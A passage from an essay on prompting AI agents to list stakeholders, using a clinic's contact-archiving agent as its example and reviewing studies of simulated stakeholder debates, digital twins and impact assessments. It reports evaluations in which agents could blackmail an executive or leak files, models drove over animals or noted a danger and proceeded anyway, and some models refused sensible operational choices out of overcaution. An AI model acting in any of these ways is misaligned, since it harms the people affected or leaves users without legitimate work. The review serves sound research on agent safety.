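A model can name more parties without naming the right ones, and it can name the right ones and still act badly. Cooper and Velásquez measured only the number of names. This becomes obvious when they use another model to improve the prompt automatically, by minimising this penalty:

```
penalty = max(0, 4 - stakeholders named) + max(0, 2 - uncertainties stated)
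```

If the clinic's agent named the office manager, the receptionist, the messaging company and the company that hosts the contact list, then added that the size of the saving and the date of the next bill are uncertain, its penalty would be zero, even though it had not mentioned any patients. An agent that wrote only "37 of these patients have a test due" would have a penalty of 5.

The improved prompt tells the model to aim for at least six stakeholders and adds that a background figure or a future generation is "almost always relevant". Grok's average rose from 5.0 stakeholders to 7.8, and every model's answers became shorter. But a longer list isn't always better. Ajmani and colleagues imagine a prison owner who profits from harsh sentences, and including that owner would raise the count as much as including the defendant.

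DailyDilemmas also makes it easy to name the right people, because it consists of short descriptions of everyday personal and civic problems that mention people such as the sick colleague. By contrast, the 37 patients aren't mentioned in the clinic manager's request, and a model that only writes an answer can't look them up.

The five sections may affect decisions as well as the names. Cooper and Velásquez report that the prompt lowers "decision entropy", which means that a model's choices on the same dilemma vary less from run to run. They didn't check whether the more frequent choice was the better one.

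The other hint that the five sections help comes from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to ten internet forum posts where the person asking for advice was in the wrong. The model accepted the writer's framing in 50% of cases when prompted to think step by step, and in none when prompted with the five sections. The clinic's agent would be making the same mistake if it accepted that 400 contacts are "inactive". But ten posts is a very small sample, and the model scored its own answers.

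### Three simulated stakeholders vote

A single narrator may list other people's interests and still favour their own. Cooper and Velásquez therefore extended the prompt to a debate among three model-written characters: the person who formally decides, the party most affected, and a third party. Each writes a five-section statement, replies to the others and restates its position. A moderator, also a model, writes a compromise, and each character accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it. The moderator then adds the requested changes, and the characters vote yes or no on the result.

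The researchers ran 100 debates on five difficult cases, including a whistleblower at a drug company and an engineer working on self-driving cars, and compared this procedure with simpler ones.

| Procedure | Debates in which all three agreed |
|---|---|
| The characters choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| They can propose new actions, and a moderator suggests a compromise | 9% |
| They respond to the compromise and can ask for changes | 0% |
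| The moderator includes their changes, and they vote yes or no | 95% |

The rise from 6% to 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures measure different kinds of agreement. In the simplest procedure, three characters with conflicting interests had to settle on the same action. In the final one, each had to say whether it could accept a proposal that had just been rewritten to meet its demands, and it could no longer make new ones. The 95% also excludes 18 debates that never produced a compromise to vote on. Including those, 78 of the 100 debates ended in a unanimous vote.

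It isn't clear that the stakeholder prompt caused the result either. In a later comparison on 30 everyday dilemmas, the researchers kept the procedure and the moderator the same and changed only the characters' instructions. The characters agreed in 52% of debates with the five-section stakeholder prompt and in 63% with plain step-by-step instructions. Fewer debates ended in firm rejection with the five-section prompt (8% against 17%), so it may still help with the hardest disagreements.

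Only 4 of the 246 individual votes on the original cases were rejections. All four came from the affected party or the third party, in cases where meeting one character's demand damaged another's interests. Cooper and Velásquez suggest that a system could pass these cases to a person, which seems the most useful idea in the experiment. But a proposal that all three characters accept may still be bad for the real people they represent. Cooper and Velásquez warn that "procedural multi-stakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent", and they recommend the prompt to make reasoning easier to audit, not as a safety guarantee.

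### What happens when the model can act

Cooper and Velásquez ran one test of their prompt on agents with tools. They gave the four models two scenarios in which an office agent could blackmail an executive or leak confidential files to a competitor, and ran each scenario three times with each prompt. None of the 48 runs ended in harm, with or without the five sections, so the test couldn't show an improvement. They think developers have probably trained newer models to handle these well-known scenarios.

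In the test's blackmail scenario, all 12 runs with the five-section prompt reached the length limit before the agent stated its decision. The reasoning was heading towards a refusal each time, but the agent used its whole allowance considering stakeholders and never acted.

Among preprints available by October 2026, no later study appears to have tested whether prompting a tool-using agent to list stakeholders changes what it does. The nearest work uses other kinds of instruction. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has an agent reason over a diagram of causes and harms before it acts. The diagram resembles a filled-in matrix but is organised around risks instead of people. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan physical actions, having the model reflect on its plan made the plans safer, especially with stronger models, but often reduced the number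 of tasks completed.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative experiment. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest, and when an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or use a little extra fuel to go round it. Each model played the same 30 shifts under two versions of the instructions. In one, the team's score depended on the crops and on working well together. In the other, it also depended on whether the drivers behaved morally, but the instructions didn't define "moral" or mention animals. Without the moral criterion, all six reasoning models drove over more than 84% of the animals they met. With it, five of the six drove over fewer than 6%.

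So an instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot even if it doesn't list any stakeholders. But the conditions were very favourable. The software stopped the tractor, named the animal, stated the cost of sparing it and offered three options, so the model had nothing to find out. The moral criterion also made models avoid worthless hay bales more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol went round almost everything, which suggests some of the effect was general caution.

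The effect was also easy to weaken. When the researchers added four bullet points about how the tractor drives, Claude Sonnet 5 went from driving over 3% of the animals to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the content of the bullet points weakened the moral instruction. An office agent's standing instructions are mostly operating details, and a developer who tested a stakeholder prompt by itself would miss this interference.

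Four of the models had also taken a test by some of the same researchers in which an agent books travel and nothing points out the harm to animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid it seem to be separate abilities, and a prompt that lists stakeholders is mainly meant to help a model notice harms.

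Other work finds models that state a principle and then break it. *CORDA* (2026) tests models with prompts that tell them how to rank moral considerations. One small model, Command-R 7B, acknowledged the ranking but chose an action that violated it. Models were more likely to ignore the ranking when following it meant harming somebody directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" once models work as autonomous agents.

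A good test of a stakeholder prompt would have to vary how much the agent must work out for itself. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) has three suitable conditions. In the first, the agent's instructions state the harm. In the second, they give the facts and leave the agent to infer the harm. In the third, the agent has to find the facts with its mail tools. The clinic's agent is in the third situation, so a prompt that helped only when the agent already had the facts would not save the 37 reminders.

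The test would also need harmless cases, because otherwise a prompt that only made the agent overcautious would look like a success. In *ManagerBench*, GPT-4o chose the harmless option in 44% of the scenarios about harm to people, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96%. When the only harm was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, the operational goal was the sensible choice, and GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4 only 13%. A stakeholder prompt that made an agent behave like Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-4o would prevent many harms, but the agent would also leave most of the clinic's contacts unarchived.

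## What is lost when no stakeholder takes part

A stakeholder prompt can make an agent write about the clinic's patients, but the patients take no part. In an ethical matrix workshop or a value-sensitive design project, they or somebody speaking for them would normally take part. (Salience theory has no such procedure.) An agent that fills in the form alone leaves out most of the work the form was designed to organise.

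### The work around the form

Filling in the cells is a small part of the workshops that Mepham and colleagues describe. Organisers first look for participants and speakers, then send out briefing papers five weeks ahead. Every affected group should have a representative, including a proxy for farm animals or wildlife, and an expert workshop may benefit from including both strong supporters and strong opponents of the technology. Participants hear and question a balanced set of experts, work through the cells, and can revise their assessments after more discussion. Afterwards the organisers send everyone a transcript and a draft report so they can check how the report uses their comments.

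The manual describes the matrix as a substantive tool as well as a procedural one, so users have to engage with the issues rather than treat it as "ticking boxes". They should imagine themselves in each group's position in turn. Since ethics is about caring for others, someone who cared about nobody else couldn't use the matrix at all, according to the manual.

It is hard to tell whether a language model cares about anyone, but easier to check whether it acts as if it does. Someone who cares about cows will let the cells for cows in the matrix affect the decision. Zhou and colleagues saw agents note a danger and go ahead anyway, and those agents would fail this check.

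The manual also says that imagining other people's positions may matter less when a committee includes representatives of every group. So imagination partly makes up for absent stakeholders, and an agent working alone has only imagination to rely on.

Value-sensitive design requires empirical work with the people concerned. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with lived experience of depression as they used a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers didn't release the chatbot for everyday use, because that might have been risky. The scenarios, such as explaining depression to a trusted person, came from strategies that people with depression had reported as effective in an earlier study. The participants valued information, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and help in a crisis, and they were much more excited about such chatbots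 than the experts who had written about the dangers. The researchers didn't take this excitement as proof of safety, and they used the five values to work out where harm might arise.

### Facts that only the affected people have

In the British study of cleaning up polluted land, five groups used the same matrix and raised different issues. People from industry complained that contractors carried the liability for a site, which held back trials by small firms. One group of the public asked whether children would be safe in houses built on cleaned land, and whether people could grow vegetables there. Another thought that neighbours' acceptance of a slow clean-up would depend mainly on the health risk. Campaigners worried that companies would go on polluting if they could clean up later.

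A current model could probably produce most of this list. It would be less able to tell which of these issues mattered to the people living near a particular site. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 people in the United States to imagine uses of AI and the effects of developing or not developing each one. The participants named harms, such as distrust of institutions, that complement those on experts' lists. Their final judgements also tracked the effects of not developing a use more closely than the effects of developing it, so a list of only a new system's harms would have missed much of what seemed to determine those judgements.

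The clinic's records show who has a test due, but they may not show that one patient reads text messages but can't read letters, or that another uses the reminders to arrange time off work. The cell for the 363 other patients' autonomy is marked "unknown" because nobody has asked them.

### Asking a model to play the patients

A developer might try to fill such gaps by giving a model each patient's details and asking it to answer as that patient. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of that person. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

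Accuracy in this table depends on the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's. If the twin answers 6 and the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale, the twin scores 0.833.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
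| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over having no information. The correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguished between people, improved more but was still weak. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232.

The twins were more useful for estimating averages. On a typical outcome, their average was about as far from the true one as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. Adding more twins wouldn't make the estimate more accurate, because some of their errors are in the same direction. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more accurate for richer and better-educated participants. Their answers were also more favourable to hiring by algorithm than those of the people they imitated,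 and rated online targeting as less intrusive. An agent that asked such twins whether its decisions were acceptable might well get an answer biased in its favour.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, used 15 rounds of an American opinion survey to compare eight models with real subgroups that share more than one characteristic, such as Black Republicans. If a model takes both race and party into account, its mistakes about Black Republicans should combine its mistakes about Black people with its mistakes about Republicans. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, its mistakes about one of the two broader groups explained its mistakes about the subgroup better than both together.

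Because of noise, this measure would have been about 40% for GPT-4o-mini if the model had combined both characteristics perfectly and 84% if it had always dropped one. The actual figure was 78%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same on a smaller set of questions. The models were especially likely to drop race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real opinions. Telling a model to take both characteristics into account didn't help. The survey covers closed questions in English from 2017 to 2021, so the result may not carry over to what patients want from a clinic. But a simulated patient who is both elderly and a recent immigrant might still answer as if they were only one of these.

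Other evidence suggests that models distort groups. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that compared 3,200 people across 16 identities with models told to adopt those identities. The title of their study includes the claim that models can "harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups".

Simulation works for some purposes. The same review lists an experiment in which people's skill at leading teams of AI agents correlated strongly (0.81) with their skill at leading human teams. *StreetDesignAI* (2026), which presents a system that gives street designers feedback from simulated cyclists, cites earlier work in which simulated users gave more informative feedback than real users did. It also acknowledges that models may misrepresent marginalised users, and it bases its simulated cyclists on data from real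 ones.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* recommends checking a model against human responses for every new application. A clinic that surveyed its patients to check the simulation would get many of the answers it wanted from the survey itself, at least for the first decision.

### Who decides what counts as a harm

Even if a twin correctly predicted that a patient wouldn't mind losing her reminders, she could still object that nobody had asked her, because predicting her answer is different from getting her permission. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) similarly distinguish subjects, whose behaviour other people observe, model and act on, from participants, whose knowledge and priorities shape the process. Making the simulation more accurate doesn't make the patient a participant. Luo and colleagues want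 affected communities to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes that count before anyone builds a simulation, since asking for comments afterwards gives them much less influence.

How much is lost depends on the decision. Friends can guess each other's coffee orders without injustice, and few patients would want to be consulted on whether reminders go out at nine or ten. A patient has a much stronger claim to a say in how she hears about her own tests.

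The original procedures don't give everyone this authority either. In what the manual calls a top-down workshop, the organisers specify most of the cells, and in any workshop a proxy speaks for the cows. So speaking for someone else can be legitimate. But a workshop proxy has only that job, and other participants can question what the proxy says, whereas an agent speaks for every party at once with nobody there to question it.

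A chance to object is different from a chance to specify one's interests. Objecting requires notice, time, and someone who has to respond, but no knowledge of ethical principles. *Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers not to assume what communities want, and to identify stakeholders before development begins so that they can take part or object.

Of the losses when an agent works alone, this may be the easiest to repair. The clinic's agent could send each patient a last message saying that the reminders will stop unless the patient replies. That would give hundreds of people a say with only one message each. It isn't enough for the 37 patients with a test due, because some numbers will be out of date and silence doesn't mean that a patient agrees. But it would be far better than a vote among characters written by a model, as in the debates that Cooper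 and Velásquez ran, because a real patient can reject what everyone else has accepted.

### Someone who has to answer for the weights

Organisations use algorithmic impact assessments to examine the effects of automated systems. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish the harms people experience from impacts, which are measures that stand in for harms when somebody has to account for them. For example, an environmental assessment may measure pollutants in a river, when the harm is that people fall ill. The researchers argue that an assessment creates accountability only if it goes to a forum, a body that can evaluate it and demand changes.

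When no outside body holds an organisation to account, the organisation decides which impacts to address. In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm assess its role in the conflict in Myanmar. The report found impacts on rights such as security and privacy, but according to Metcalf and colleagues it didn't mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military after the assessment and under public pressure, so the exercise had some use. But no outside body had the power to demand more, and Metcalf and colleagues found that the company had faced no firm consequences.

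Canada's government requires agencies to assess their automated decision systems through an online questionnaire, and the scores place each system in a risk tier. One question is whether the agency has assigned accountability for the system. Critics call a scored yes-or-no form shallow, because an agency can complete it without explaining how the system works.

The template for the clinic's agent has a similar weakness. The accountable person who receives the record is the office manager, who asked for the saving. In Metcalf and colleagues' terms, the clinic is both the actor and the forum. It would be better to send the three cells about missed tests to the nurse or doctor responsible for following them up, who can insist on a change and has no reason to care about the messaging bill. An outside forum would be better still, though few clinics would set one up for text messages.

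The weight an agent gives each stakeholder's interests depends partly on the company that trained the model, partly on the developer and partly on the clinic, and each can blame the others for a bad decision. Luo and colleagues want an identified party to be responsible for every consequential choice, and they don't want whoever commissions a simulation to control its validation. A named person may still weigh those interests badly, but patients can ask her for reasons, and her employer can overrule her.

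### Changing people's minds

Workshop participants can revise their assessments after hearing from each other. In comments that Mepham and colleagues collected, participants said they had learned about others' perspectives and become more open-minded, although one complained that very vocal participants could override the rest. These are impressions, so they don't show how many people changed their minds or whether their judgements improved.

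Hearing from a stakeholder could still be important because the effect can outlast the decision. A manager who hears a doctor describe chasing missing results may think differently about every list she tidies afterwards, whereas if the agent only reports 37 names, she corrects one list. An agent can also revise its assessment, but it may make the same mistake on the next task unless its developer saves the revision.

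### Compared with no reflection at all

The main reply to these objections is that nobody would hold a workshop for nearly everything an office agent does, so the realistic alternative to its own matrix is no matrix. The manual's sample budget is for a one-day event with 15 participants, a project manager, a secretary and a hired room. Compared with no matrix, the agent's version is worth having if it catches some harms without raising too many false alarms. The manual also lets individuals use the matrix, though it names the lack of different viewpoints as their main limitation. An agent has some advantages over a committee, since it doesn't get tired and no loud participant can drown out the others.

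This reply seems right for a single booking, but it is weaker when the agent's form replaces something people would otherwise have done. Luo and colleagues worry that a legislator who can't question a simulation may let it replace her own judgement, and a busy manager might do the same with a neat table of scores.

The reply also treats each action as a separate decision. The manager's instruction to archive everyone who hadn't visited in 24 months is a rule the clinic could apply every year. Hundreds of actions a day may belong to only a few dozen kinds, and the clinic could discuss each kind once.

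### A matrix that people make and an agent consults

People could therefore specify and weigh the matrix's cells at design time, and the agent could look up the result at run time. The clinic could invite the office manager, a receptionist, a nurse, a doctor and four patients to spend an evening doing this for the agent's most common jobs. Beforehand, the organiser could try out the questions on simulated patients. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers practised on simulated interviewees, which helped them find gaps in their questions and reconsider whom to interview. They also saw risks, for example that fluent simulated answers could hide a weak question.

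At the meeting, one patient says that she never opens letters. The group writes this entry for any action that stops a patient's messages:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What patients need | To hear about tests that a doctor has ordered, by a route they use |
| Check first | The list of tests due |
| If the patient is on it | Keep the reminders and tell the nurse |
| If not | Send one last message, wait 14 days, and archive unless the patient replies |
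| Who answers for the rule | The nurse |
| Review | After six months, or after a complaint |

When the manager asks the agent to archive the 400 contacts, it finds the entry, checks the list and keeps the 37. It messages the other 363, and if 20 of them reply, it archives 343. The clinic saves slightly less, and does so two weeks later, but the manager doesn't have to read a matrix. In the agent's own version, keeping the 37 infringed the manager's autonomy because it changed her instruction, whereas now the agent is following a rule she helped to write.

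The arrangement also supplies some of what the agent lacked, including a fact about letters that wasn't in the records and a named person whom patients can complain to. But four patients can't represent 400, and people who have stopped visiting the clinic are the least likely to come to a meeting there. The rule can also go out of date. If doctors stop clearing old entries from the list of tests, the agent will keep contacts for no reason until somebody reviews the rule.

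### An action nobody foresaw

Some months later, the manager asks the agent to delete voicemail recordings more than 90 days old to save on storage costs. Nobody at the meeting had mentioned voicemail. Three of the recordings are the clinic's only evidence that patients withdrew permission for staff to discuss their results with a relative.

If the software treats a missing entry as permission, the agent deletes everything. If it treats a missing entry as a ban, the agent refuses most new requests and the staff stop using it. The people at the meeting could have agreed on a general rule, such as requiring the agent to stop when an action can't be undone and affects patients who won't find out. That rule would apply to the voicemail request, and the agent could suggest moving the recordings to cheaper storage. The agent would still have no information about the three recordings, and its draft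 matrix might contain only "unknown". The receptionist who took the calls might remember them if someone asked her.

The agent could also make a worse mistake by choosing the entry about stopping a patient's messages as the nearest match, since both cases concern patients, messages and money. It would check whether any of the callers had a test due, find none, and delete the recordings. The log would then show that the agent had followed a rule patients had approved, although nobody had approved the deletion. To prevent such false matches, the developer can have ordinary code match entries by tool and type of record, instead of letting the model judge which cases are similar. Deleting a recording would then match no entry, and the general rule would apply.

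The manager's answer can become a draft entry for voicemail, which the next meeting can approve or change. Until then, the entry is only the judgement of the manager, who wanted to cut the storage bill.
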